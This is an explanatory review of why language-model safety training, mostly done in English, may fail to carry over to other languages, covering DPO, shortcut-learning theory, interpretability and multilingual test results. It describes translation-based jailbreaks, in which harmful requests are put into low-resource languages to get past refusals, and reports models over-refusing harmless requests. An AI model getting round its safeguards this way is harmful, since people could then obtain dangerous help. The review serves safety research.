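# When Safety Training Overfits to the Dominant Language of Its Data

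## Safety training, and how much of it is in English

Safety training is fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples) that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Developers need it because a model trained to predict text learns both how to bake bread and how to launder money, and that training doesn't teach it to treat questions about the two differently. Most of the safety training examples that developers and researchers share are in English, but the models answer in dozens of languages, and many refuse harmful requests less reliably in some of those languages than in English.

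The discussion goes back to 2023, when Yong, Menghini and Bach, in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages. The rate was under 1% in English and between 16% and 53% in each of the four languages alone, so the 79% applies to an attacker who can try all four.

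The obvious explanation for weaker safety in other languages is that most of the training data is in English. From English examples, a model might learn something about harm, which would carry over to Zulu, or it might only learn to answer certain English words with a stock apology. It is hard to tell which happens, partly because languages with little safety data tend to have little data of any other kind, so a model's failures in them could also come from a poor grasp of the language.

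### From raw text to refusals

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous collection of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, reports using 6.2 trillion tokens for the larger base model in *Olmo 3* (2025). Text collections this large usually contain many languages in very unequal amounts, so a model becomes fluent in some, passable in others, and partly able to understand a few that nobody meant to include.

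A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to do so on requests that the developer has paired with desired answers, raising the probability of those answers. In a safety example, the request might be for a convincing phishing email and the answer might be a polite refusal.

Preference training usually follows, using examples that each contain a request, a better answer and a worse one. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built a simple dataset of this kind, RefusEU, in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. It has over 4,000 harmful requests in each of twelve European languages, with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful reply as the rejected one. The refusals came from a Llama model instructed to refuse, and the harmful replies came from a copy of Llama without its refusal behaviour.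 For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, every preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and every rejected one from a very small Qwen model, so the pairs contrasted strong and weak answers rather than specifically refusal and compliance.

A common way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from an older and more laborious method. The older method supposes that every answer $y$ to a request $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that people prefer one answer to another with a probability that depends only on the difference between the two scores. The developer first trains a separate model to estimate the score. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started. Rafailov and colleagues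 noticed that the ideal end point of this procedure has a known formula. Let $\rho(y)$ be the probability of an answer under the trained model divided by its probability under the model that training started from, so that a value of 10 means the answer has become ten times as probable. At the ideal end point:

$$\rho(y) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for straying. Solving for the score gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible answers, depends on the request alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of one answer from the score of another to the same request. What remains needs no separate scoring model:

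$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbols are these:

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ is the loss, the number that training tries to make small.
- $x$ is the request, $y_w$ the preferred answer (w for "winning") and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one.
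- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it.
- $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with those weights gives answer $y$ to request $x$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a fixed copy of the model as SFT left it.
- $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the ratio from before, now for the model in training: how many times as probable it makes answer $y$ as the reference does.
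- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model near the reference; a larger value means less drift.

At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then makes the refusal ten times as probable and the harmful reply a tenth as probable, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.46 and the loss falls to 0.49. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and it has the most effect on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

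Only the gap between the two answers counts, which has an odd consequence. The Swiss team behind the open model Apertus, in *Apertus* (2025), points out that methods like DPO can lower the probability of both answers at once, so that probability flows to replies that appear nowhere in the data. (For Apertus itself they chose a related method that uses absolute scores.)

The average covers only the requests in $\mathcal{D}$. If $\mathcal{D}$ holds only English requests, the loss does not directly constrain what the model does with a request in Zulu. The same weights handle both languages, so English updates may well change the Zulu answers too, but the formula does not determine how much or whether in the right direction.

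### What the tests count

A refusal is a reply that declines the request. The unsafe-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully. Researchers also call it attack success rate, jailbreak success rate or compliance rate, and Meta calls it the violation rate in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The unsafe-answer rate and the refusal rate need not add up to 100%, because a model can also reply with nonsense or translate the request instead of answering it. Yong and colleagues labelled such replies "unclear".

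A model that refused every request would never give an unsafe answer, but it would be useless, so careful studies also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. This is called false refusal or, in many papers, over-refusal. The informative test requests are harmless but resemble harmful ones. For example, one of Meta's asks how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend who always acts like the main character. Training data needs harmless examples of this sort too. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which describes the open safety dataset WildJailbreak, reports experiments in which models trained only on harmful requests became overly cautious.

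Hundreds of thousands of answers in sixty languages are too many for people to read, so researchers usually have another language model grade them. *WildGuard* (2024) presents one such judge, a fine-tuned version of the small model Mistral-7B that detects harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. But because the judge is also a language model, it may be weakest in the languages where the test matters most. For RefusEU, Krasnodębska and colleagues used two judges, and a third where the first two disagreed. The first two differed noticeably in how they labelled requests.

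Human checks are rarer. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, asked safety experts who were native or fluent speakers of eleven languages to review a sample of automatically generated test requests. The experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. False-refusal rates on those requests may therefore be too high, since some refusals counted as false were arguably right.

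The last basic term is resource level, which runs from high-resource languages, with a lot of text available for training, to low-resource languages, with little. The review *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale by Joshi and co-authors that sorts languages into six classes, from 5 ("the winners") down to 0 ("the left-behinds", with virtually no digital text). But many studies set their own cutoffs. The 2023 GPT-4 study put Hindi among the high-resource languages, while the RefusEU study counts Polish and Czech as low-resource. Averages for "low-resource languages" in two papers can therefore cover quite different sets of languages.

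### Overfitting to English, and four other ways to explain a weak refusal

"Overfitting to English" means learning a rule that fits the English training examples but fails in other languages. This differs from the textbook sense, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same kind. A model that overfits to English can refuse new harmful requests in English and still fail to refuse them in Zulu.

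One model might refuse whenever its answer would help somebody do harm, while another might say "Sorry, but I can't assist with that" (GPT-4's stock refusal in 2023) whenever a request contains English words like "bomb" or "hack". The two might score about the same on a typical English dataset, and telling them apart would require changing the language or wording of the requests. Real models presumably fall somewhere between. Yong and colleagues describe their result with a related term, "mismatched generalization", meaning that the model's abilities extend to a language but its safety training does not.

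A weak refusal in another language is not enough to show that the model has learned the narrow rule, because at least four other explanations could also account for it.

The model may understand the language poorly. If so, it should also do badly on ordinary tasks, and its harmful answers should mostly be useless. GPT-4 showed some of this in 2023, when two thirds of its answers to the Hmong requests were unclear and it sometimes took the "script" in a request for a hacking script to mean a stage play. But many of its answers in low-resource languages were coherent, on topic and harmful when translated back into English, so poor understanding cannot fully explain the harmful answers, even in 2023.

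A model may be able to answer a request without recognising the harm in it. This seems most likely with slang and local references. A model that recognises the extremist groups covered in English newspapers may not recognise a regional one, or a slur that only one community uses. Meta's testers saw Llama 3 misinterpret such references, although sometimes so badly that its answer was harmless.

The model may instead recognise the harm but not act on it. In that case, it internally separates harmful from harmless requests in, say, Swahili, but this does not trigger a refusal, a response it learned mostly in English. The user gets the same answer as when the model fails to recognise the harm, so telling the two failures apart takes measurements inside the model.

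The fault may also lie in the test, because many multilingual test sets consist of machine-translated English requests that researchers did not check, as Krasnodębska and colleagues found in their review. If a translation loses the request's harmful meaning, the model will give a harmless answer and look safer than it is. If a translation garbles the words that signal harm but leaves the purpose clear, the model may look less safe than it would with a native speaker's phrasing. Yong and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-4's many unclear answers came from bad translation of the requests or from its weak command of the languages.

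These four explanations compete with one another, but not all of them compete with overfitting. Poor understanding and bad translation would cause a gap between languages even if developers balanced their safety data perfectly. Failing to recognise harm, and recognising it without refusing, are forms that overfitting to English could take inside a model, though too little pretraining in a language could also cause either one. All four could be true at once, each for different languages.

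*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, also lists a mix of causes: uneven pretraining across languages, too little preference data from native speakers, poor transfer of the model's internal representations of safety, and evaluation that misses cultural context. Several of these are correlated. A language short of safety data is usually also short of pretraining text, and often of good machine translation. The many graphs that show unsafe answers increasing as resource level drops are therefore about equally good evidence for overfitting, poor understanding and bad translation.

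### The languages of the data

Most open safety datasets are in English only. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024), in *SafetyPrompts*, reviewed 144 open safety datasets from June 2018 to December 2024, and 113 of them (78.5%) were in English only. Ten were in Chinese only, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one dataset each. The other 16 combined English with at least one other language. One of those 16 covers 106 languages through machine translation from English, while the remaining 143 datasets together cover 31.

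This count covers safety datasets of every purpose, and 112 of the 144 exist for testing models. Röttger and colleagues found only six that consist of good example conversations made specifically for training. The figure of 113 is therefore better evidence about the tests researchers run than about the examples models learn from, and it excludes any datasets that companies have not released.

Safety research also focuses mostly on English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, gathered nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 at the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), then dropped the 28% that did not concern safety. English-only papers outnumbered the rest in every year, by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Half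 of the English-only papers never named the language they studied. The researchers selected papers by the words "safe" and "safety" in their abstracts. They chose the venues for their linguistic diversity, so if anything the survey probably understates the field's focus on English.

Work beyond English is growing, and reviews from 2026 show which languages it covers. Krasnodębska and colleagues examined 43 studies from June 2021 to June 2025 and found 111 languages among their datasets. Chinese was the most common, with 22 datasets, followed by French with 19 and Italian with 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog had one each. About 90% of the datasets included at least one language from the top class of Joshi's scale, which ranks languages by available resources, and under 8% included any from the bottom class. Lemofouet and colleagues note that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks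 than other multilingual regions.

In October 2026, Neuwinger and colleagues still described the available safety datasets as heavily English-centric, and they gave practical reasons for this. Native speakers willing to do this work are expensive and slow to recruit. Machine translation carries over the words but not the local context. Safety-trained language models often refuse to translate harmful requests or invent new ones, which makes it harder to produce more safety data. To avoid these refusals, the researchers cut the harmful phrases out of an English request, translate the harmless remainder, and fill the gaps in the target language. This method produced more than a million requests in 44 languages, all derived from 2,500 English ones.

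Much of the multilingual material is derived from English, and a model trained on it may learn to refuse in Thai without being trained on many of the requests a Thai speaker would think of. There are exceptions. The RefusEU team, for instance, started from Polish and worked outward. Some of the largest collections also serve a different purpose. *PolyGuard* (2025) describes 1.91 million examples in 17 languages for training classifiers, which are separate models that screen the traffic to and from a chatbot. These examples don't affect the chatbot's own behavior unless a developer decides to use them for that.

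It is harder to see what developers actually train on. Among open models, Olmo 3 is unusually well documented. The SFT data for its smaller reasoning model has 2,268,468 examples, of which 89,642 (about 4%) come from three safety datasets: CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. The list of sources does not give their languages, though Neuwinger and colleagues, who also used WildGuardMix, describe their selection from it as English. A separate dataset, Aya, contributes 98,597 examples for chat and what *Olmo 3* calls "basic multilinguality". The smaller preference dataset has a similar mix, with 11,881 safety requests and 4,078 from Aya in a total of 200,000. If the safety examples are nearly all English and the Aya examples are nearly all ordinary requests with helpful answers, a model could learn to consider whether to answer requests in English but simply answer those in other languages.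 The published counts do not show whether the data is divided this way.

Apertus is a more telling case because its developers set out to serve many languages. They list more than half of its 4.2 million SFT examples under multilingual or regional sources, including 46,170 examples in Romansh. Two other sources in their table clearly relate to safety, CoCoNot and a mixed chat-and-safety set from Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron data. Together these supply 57,601 examples, about 1.4% of the total, and the table doesn't give their languages. Preference training adds some multilingual material on sensitive subjects. The 72,698 requests that *Apertus* classes as controversial include a subset of PolygloToxicityPrompts, a toxicity benchmark in 17 languages. A judge model scored answers to these controversial requests against a charter of eleven principles, one of which covers refusing harmful requests.

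Most developers disclose less than this. In 2025, Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed the top-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Of the 24 that came with a technical report, 20 supported many languages, and only five reported any multilingual safety training and adversarial testing. The other developers may have done this work without reporting it. But for most leading models at the time, outsiders who blamed a weak refusal in Bengali on English-heavy safety data were guessing what that data contained.

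Llama 3 is one of the exceptions, and Meta's account of it is the closest thing to direct evidence from a developer on this report's main question. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that safety knowledge in English "does not readily transfer to other languages", so Meta collected safety data for each language the model supports. It kept adding harmful and borderline examples while tracking both the violation rate and false refusals. Some languages benefited from training in others, while some needed more data of their own. Meta's testers attributed unsafe answers in lower-resource languages to a lack of safety data, weak generalisation or limited testing, without choosing between them, and found that the answers were often too poor to be of much use to an attacker. Meta could vary the training data and measure the result, which few outsiders can do at that scale. But in its account of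 multilingual safety, it doesn't say how much data it used for each language or which languages needed more. Its benchmarks are also internal, and Meta acknowledges that outsiders can't reproduce the numbers.

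## Why mostly English data could teach a narrow rule

In English safety data, harmful meaning and words like "bomb" mostly occur together, so a model can fit the data with a rule based on the meaning, the words, or both. The theoretical argument for overfitting is that ordinary training tends to produce a rule based on both, and the part tied to English words doesn't help the model recognize a harmful request in Swahili.

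Machine-learning researchers call such unintended rules shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines them as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in more challenging conditions. An image classifier may miss a cow on a beach because nearly all the cows in its training photographs stood on grass. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with every star in the top right or bottom left of the picture and every moon in one of the other two corners. The network used position instead of shape, and once the researchers changed the positions it did no better than guessing. A test with the original layout could not have exposed this, just as a typical English safety benchmark cannot expose a rule that works only in English.

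### Which rule training settles on

When several rules fit the data perfectly, the training procedure determines which one the model learns. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) worked this out in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and classify by the sign of the total. Their theorem concerns gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. They use the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-u})$, where $u$ is an example's score, with its sign set so that positive means correctly classified. (DPO's loss has the same form, with the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer as $u$.) The theorem assumes that the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly.

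On separable data the loss never quite reaches zero. Scaling up the weights of a correct rule always lowers it a bit more, so the weights keep growing, and only their proportions can settle. Soudry and colleagues proved that the proportions approach those of the maximum-margin rule $\hat w$:

$$\frac{w(t)}{\lVert w(t)\rVert} \to \frac{\hat w}{\lVert \hat w\rVert}, \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_n\, w\cdot x_n \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } n$$

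Here $w(t)$ is the list of weights after $t$ steps, $x_n$ holds the features of training example $n$, $y_n$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on its class, and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. $\hat w$ is the list of weights with the smallest $\lVert w\rVert^2$ that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Training moves the weights in the direction of $\hat w$ because the loss on an example falls exponentially as its score rises. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary supply almost all the remaining gradient, and each step pushes the boundary further away from them.

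### A request with two features

Suppose a model reduces each request to two numbers: $h$, how strongly it registers a harmful meaning, and $s$, how much harm-associated English wording the request contains. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) divides requests in much the same way to study what models learn from stock refusals. The training data has harmful English requests at $(h, s) = (1, 1)$ and harmless ones at $(0, 0)$, and the model refuses when a score computed from $h$ and $s$ is positive.

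The rules $2h - 1$, $2s - 1$ and $h + s - 1$ all give the harmful requests $+1$ and the harmless ones $-1$. The squared weights on the two features add up to 4 for each of the first two rules but only 2 for $h + s - 1$. The theorem also counts the constant as a weight, but it is $-1$ in all three rules, so $h + s - 1$ is the maximum-margin rule. It uses both features because splitting the weight equally between them gives the same outputs with a smaller sum of squares.

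Now the model receives a harmful request in Swahili. The request contains no English, so $s = 0$, and the model understands it imperfectly, so let $h = 0.6$. That number is invented, but Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) found in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* that harmful requests score lower on an internal measure of harmfulness in low-resource languages. The request scores $-0.4$, so the model answers it. Even if the model understood the request perfectly ($h = 1$), the score would be 0, which is on the boundary.

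Different training data gives different rules:

| Training data | Maximum-margin rule | Harmful Swahili, $h = 0.6$ | Harmful Swahili, $h = 1$ | Harmless English with alarming words, $h = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | $h + s - 1$ | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| English plus harmful Swahili at (0.6, 0) | $3.33h - 1$ | +1 | +2.33 | −1 |
| English plus harmless English with alarming words at (0, 1) | $2h - 1$ | +0.2 | +1 | −1 |
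| English only, wording signal twice as strong ($s = 2$) | $0.4h + 0.8s - 1$ | −0.76 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

When training includes harmful Swahili requests, meaning alone has to raise their score from $-1$ to $+1$. The meaning signal in those requests is only 0.6, so it needs a weight of $2/0.6$, or about 3.33. With that weight, harmful English requests score 2.33 from meaning alone, so any weight on wording is unnecessary.

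Adding harmless English requests with alarming words also removes the weight on wording, even with no Swahili in the data. Real safety datasets such as WildJailbreak contain some requests like this, so they are less ambiguous than the data in the first row. It is hard to say how much less, because nobody knows how many such examples it takes to offset the rest.

Doubling the wording signal makes the problem worse, because a feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to have the same effect. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, proved that a maximum-margin rule can depend more on a shortcut with large values than on a feature that is always right. In their experiment, one of 300 features always matched the correct label, and a shortcut ten times as large matched it 90% of the time. A linear model classified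 all 1,000 training examples correctly, partly by memorising noise in those where the shortcut was wrong. On data where the shortcut matched only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy fell below 40%, worse than chance.

### What the example leaves out

Real fine-tuning stops long before the theorem's limit. The distance to the maximum-margin rule shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. The result of a short run therefore depends heavily on the starting weights. With English-only data, $h$ and $s$ are equal in every example, so each step changes both weights by the same amount. If the weight on meaning was larger after pretraining, it stays larger by the same amount.

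There is some evidence that pretraining does this. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, fine-tuned versions of the language model RoBERTa on data that fitted two rules equally well, one about grammar (such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing") and one about the surface of the text (such as whether it contains "the"). They then tested the models on sentences where the rules disagreed. Most models pretrained on up to a billion words could represent both features but generally followed the surface rule. Only the standard RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, favoured the grammatical rule with any regularity, and it still often used the surface rule.

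Warstadt and colleagues also replaced a small part of the ambiguous data with examples that fitted only the grammatical rule. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to that rule when these examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the data. Models pretrained on 10 or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on a million never fully switched. Current models are trained on hundreds of times as much text as RoBERTa, which should make them favour deeper rules. But the experiment tested grammatical features in English sentences, and a preference for meaning learned mostly from English text might be weaker in Swahili.

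The example also takes the features as given, whereas a neural network learns them. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a small network trained from scratch on a task where the correct answer depended on whether two inputs differed, but a third input usually predicted that answer. The network learned this shortcut first, and it learned the real rule more slowly when the shortcut was stronger. When exceptions to the shortcut were vanishingly rare, the network got nearly all of them wrong, even with enough data to have learned the real rule if there were no shortcut. With a fixed share of exceptions, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the shortcut. Safety data with almost no harmful requests outside English looks more like the case with vanishingly rare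 exceptions, but a pretrained model doesn't start from scratch.

The result also depends on the optimiser. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which adapts each weight's step size separately. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (Zhang, Zou and Cao, 2024) proved that Adam approaches a rule that minimises the largest single weight instead of the sum of squares. For the English-only data, that rule is still $h + s - 1$. With the harmful Swahili requests added, the largest weight is the 3.33 on meaning, and any weight on wording from $-1.33$ to 3.33 does equally well, so a weight of zero on wording is no longer guaranteed. However, *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam can behave like plain gradient descent on some datasets if it processes one example at a time. The margin also does not fully explain shortcut learning, because *Shortcut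 Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports it under a squared-error loss, which does not push margins ever higher.

Finally, the model can detect the language of a request. If we add a third feature that is 1 for Swahili and 0 for English, training on harmful Swahili requests gives the rule $1.36h + 0.64s + 1.19 - 1$ for Swahili requests. A completely harmless Swahili request then scores $+0.19$, and the model refuses it. Adding harmless Swahili requests to the training data restores $3.33h - 1$. A developer who adds only harmful examples in a new language may therefore teach the model to refuse harmless requests in that language too.

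### Meaning shared between languages

The shortcut argument could be wrong because a multilingual model may represent a request's meaning in much the same way in every language. If refusal depends on that shared representation, safety training in English should carry over to Swahili with little or no Swahili safety data.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from Claude's developer, Anthropic, reports features shared across English, French and Chinese in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers traced the model's computations using a more interpretable stand-in for it. They say this gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, without claiming that they are typical.

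Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *When Meanings Meet*, because they changed a model's internal activity and observed the effect on its output. They recorded the activity of EuroLLM, a small European model, as it translated a word such as "mill" between several pairs of languages, and averaged the recordings. They then inserted the average while the model was translating a different word, such as "skirt", between two other languages. If the average carried a meaning independent of language, the model should produce the word for "mill" in the new output language. For most language pairs, this worked at least as well as asking for the translation directly, and it did so from early in pretraining. The averages excluded English, so the shared representation was not simply English.

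However, languages with a smaller share of the training data connected less well to this shared space. EuroLLM mostly failed to translate to or from Swahili and Welsh, which were not in its training data. Cantonese wasn't either, but the model handled it fairly well, probably because Cantonese resembles Mandarin. All the test words were nouns, and a model that understands single nouns may still fail to recognise that a whole request is dangerous.

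*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) suggests that the sharing between languages doesn't come from English dominating the data, because its models, trained on different mixtures of languages, developed shared internal circuits even when no language dominated. But models also keep language-specific components. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) identifies tens of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that track the meaning of a word in any language, mostly in the early and middle layers, and hundreds that track the language itself, which are most numerous in the final layers.

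Two studies seem to conflict on whether models process a language the same way in different scripts. Serbian speakers use both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, so Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, could compare the same 30 sentences in both. The two versions share no tokens. Of all the internal features active for either version, 58% were active for both, compared with 28% for unrelated sentences. The overlap grew from 50% in the smallest Gemma model to 65% in the largest. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, compared Hindi in its own script with Hindi in Latin letters and found that models used almost entirely different units for each, even at 8 and 9 billion parameters.

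Most of this conflict probably comes from what each study counted. Karne counted every active feature, while Verma and colleagues counted only units that respond mainly to one language, which excludes shared units by design. They also transliterated their Hindi automatically, whereas Serbian text is plentiful in both alphabets. Together, the studies suggest that models share much of their representation of meaning across the languages they handle well, but also have components specific to particular scripts and languages.

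But a shared representation makes transfer possible without guaranteeing it. In the two-feature example, it would raise $h$ for Swahili towards 1, but the rule $h + s - 1$ would still leave the request on the boundary. Similarly, the models with little pretraining in Warstadt and colleagues' experiments represented the grammar but still relied on surface features.

### How to tell the two explanations apart

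False refusals offer one test of whether a model's refusals depend on English wording. If they do, the model should refuse a harmless question like "How do I kill a Python process?" more often in English than in a faithful translation. A model with a good rule about harm should rarely refuse such questions in any language. But a model could also react to the concept of killing in any language, without considering whether anyone would get hurt. It would refuse the translated question too, so equal rates of false refusal across languages would be evidence against a rule tied to English, but not evidence that the model learned a rule about harm.

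The two explanations also imply different results from adding a few training examples. If wording is the problem, adding a few harmful Swahili requests should help a lot in Swahili and also help in Zulu, because under the rule $3.33h - 1$ the model refuses any request with $h$ above 0.3, whatever the language. Adding harmless English requests that contain alarming words should also improve refusals in Swahili. If the model already refuses based on shared meaning and understands Swahili well, neither addition should help much. The test is less clear for languages the model understands poorly, where added examples might only lower the level of perceived harm that triggers a refusal.

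Languages that are absent from the safety data but well covered in pretraining are the most useful for telling whether a model learned a rule tied to English wording or one based on shared meaning. If the rule is tied to English wording, the model should give many more unsafe answers in these languages than in English, even though it does ordinary tasks about equally well in both. A model with a rule based on shared meaning should keep refusing reliably in any language where its general ability is strong. In languages that are also nearly absent from pretraining, refusals should be weak under either rule.

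## Tests of finished models with the same request in many languages

The simplest way to test for a gap between languages is to give a finished model the same harmful requests in several languages and compare how often it gives unsafe answers. Researchers can do this with any model they can query, even if its developer keeps the training data secret. But without that data, they usually can't identify the most informative languages, which are those the model learned well in pretraining but that were absent from its safety training.

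A single unsafe-answer rate also combines several possible causes. A high rate in Javanese could come from a model that is generally unsafe, an unusually difficult set of requests, or something about Javanese. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 English requests with translations into Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, mostly the smaller or faster versions. They ran each model at up to four settings that control how random its word choices are, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in every language, because a model that refuses once may comply on the next attempt. This produced about 1.9 million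 answers.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted 4 and 5 as safe. Two of the researchers checked 300 answers and agreed with the resulting safe or unsafe labels 93% and 97% of the time, though they relied on Google Translate for six of the ten languages.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

The method comes from educational testing, where item response theory estimates how able each student is and how hard each exam question is from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the model configuration is the student, the harmful request is the question, and a safe answer is a correct one. The probability that configuration $j$ answers request $i$ safely in language $L$ is:

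$$P(\text{safe}_{ijL}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha_i\big[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})\big]\Big)$$

The symbols are these:

- $\theta_j$ is the general safety of the configuration.
- $\delta_{jL}$ is how much safer (if positive) or less safe (if negative) that configuration is in language $L$ than in English.
- $\beta_i$ is how hard the request is to handle safely in English. It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in DPO.
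- $\gamma_L$ is the difficulty that the language adds to every request, for every configuration.
- $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of this one request in this one language, beyond what the other terms predict.
- $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as before.

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero. Suppose a request has $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0$, and a configuration has $\theta = 1$. The probability of a safe English answer is $\sigma(2)$, or 88%. If Swahili adds a difficulty of 0.3 and the configuration is 0.1 weaker in Swahili, the probability falls to $\sigma(1.2)$, or 77%. If this request also has its own extra difficulty of 0.5 in Swahili, the probability falls to 55%.

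The answers alone don't determine all these numbers. Adding 0.1 to a language's difficulty and 0.1 to every configuration's skill in that language leaves each probability unchanged, so how much of a drop is attributed to each depends on the researchers' assumptions about plausible values. $\gamma$ and $\tau$ can offset each other in a similar way. To limit this, Zhang and colleagues picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and held their $\tau$ close to zero, then used a statistical assumption that keeps most other values of $\tau$ small unless the data clearly support a large one.

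Using one $\theta$ per configuration also makes sense only if safety is mostly a single trait. This held on MultiJail, where configurations that refused one kind of harm generally refused the others, and the main factor accounted for 7.4 times as much variation as the next. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism. It could also mean that developers who train a model heavily against one kind of harm also do so for the others.

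Given one safe and one unsafe answer that were not used to fit it, the formula assigned the higher probability of safety to the safe one 94% of the time. A predictor based only on each language's average rate did so 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the researchers withheld a whole language, the formula still scored 87.5%, using estimates for the configurations and requests from the other nine languages. In this data, the combination of model and request mattered far more than the language.

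However, none of the terms represents a cause. A configuration's $\delta$ in Swahili could be negative because its safety data contained no Swahili or because it reads Swahili poorly, and the formula would give the same number either way.

### Models that are least safe in English

If English-heavy safety data always made models safest in English, no configuration should do worst there. In fact 22 of the 61 did.

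| Model family | Configurations | Unsafe-answer rate over all ten languages | Least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |
| GPT | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Gemini | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |

GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, as the usual account predicts. Grok showed the clearest reversal, giving unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of that gap came from the versions that answer without reasoning first, which gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The reasoning versions did so for 10.0% and 6.8%. Grok gave enough unsafe answers in English to make the English rate the highest of any language in the pooled data.

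The count of 22 needs careful interpretation because configurations of the same model behave similarly. Only six of the 16 underlying models were least safe in English, and four of those were Grok models. DeepSeek's unsafe-answer rate of 3% is also only about nine of 315 requests, so the results of a few requests could determine which language is its least safe.

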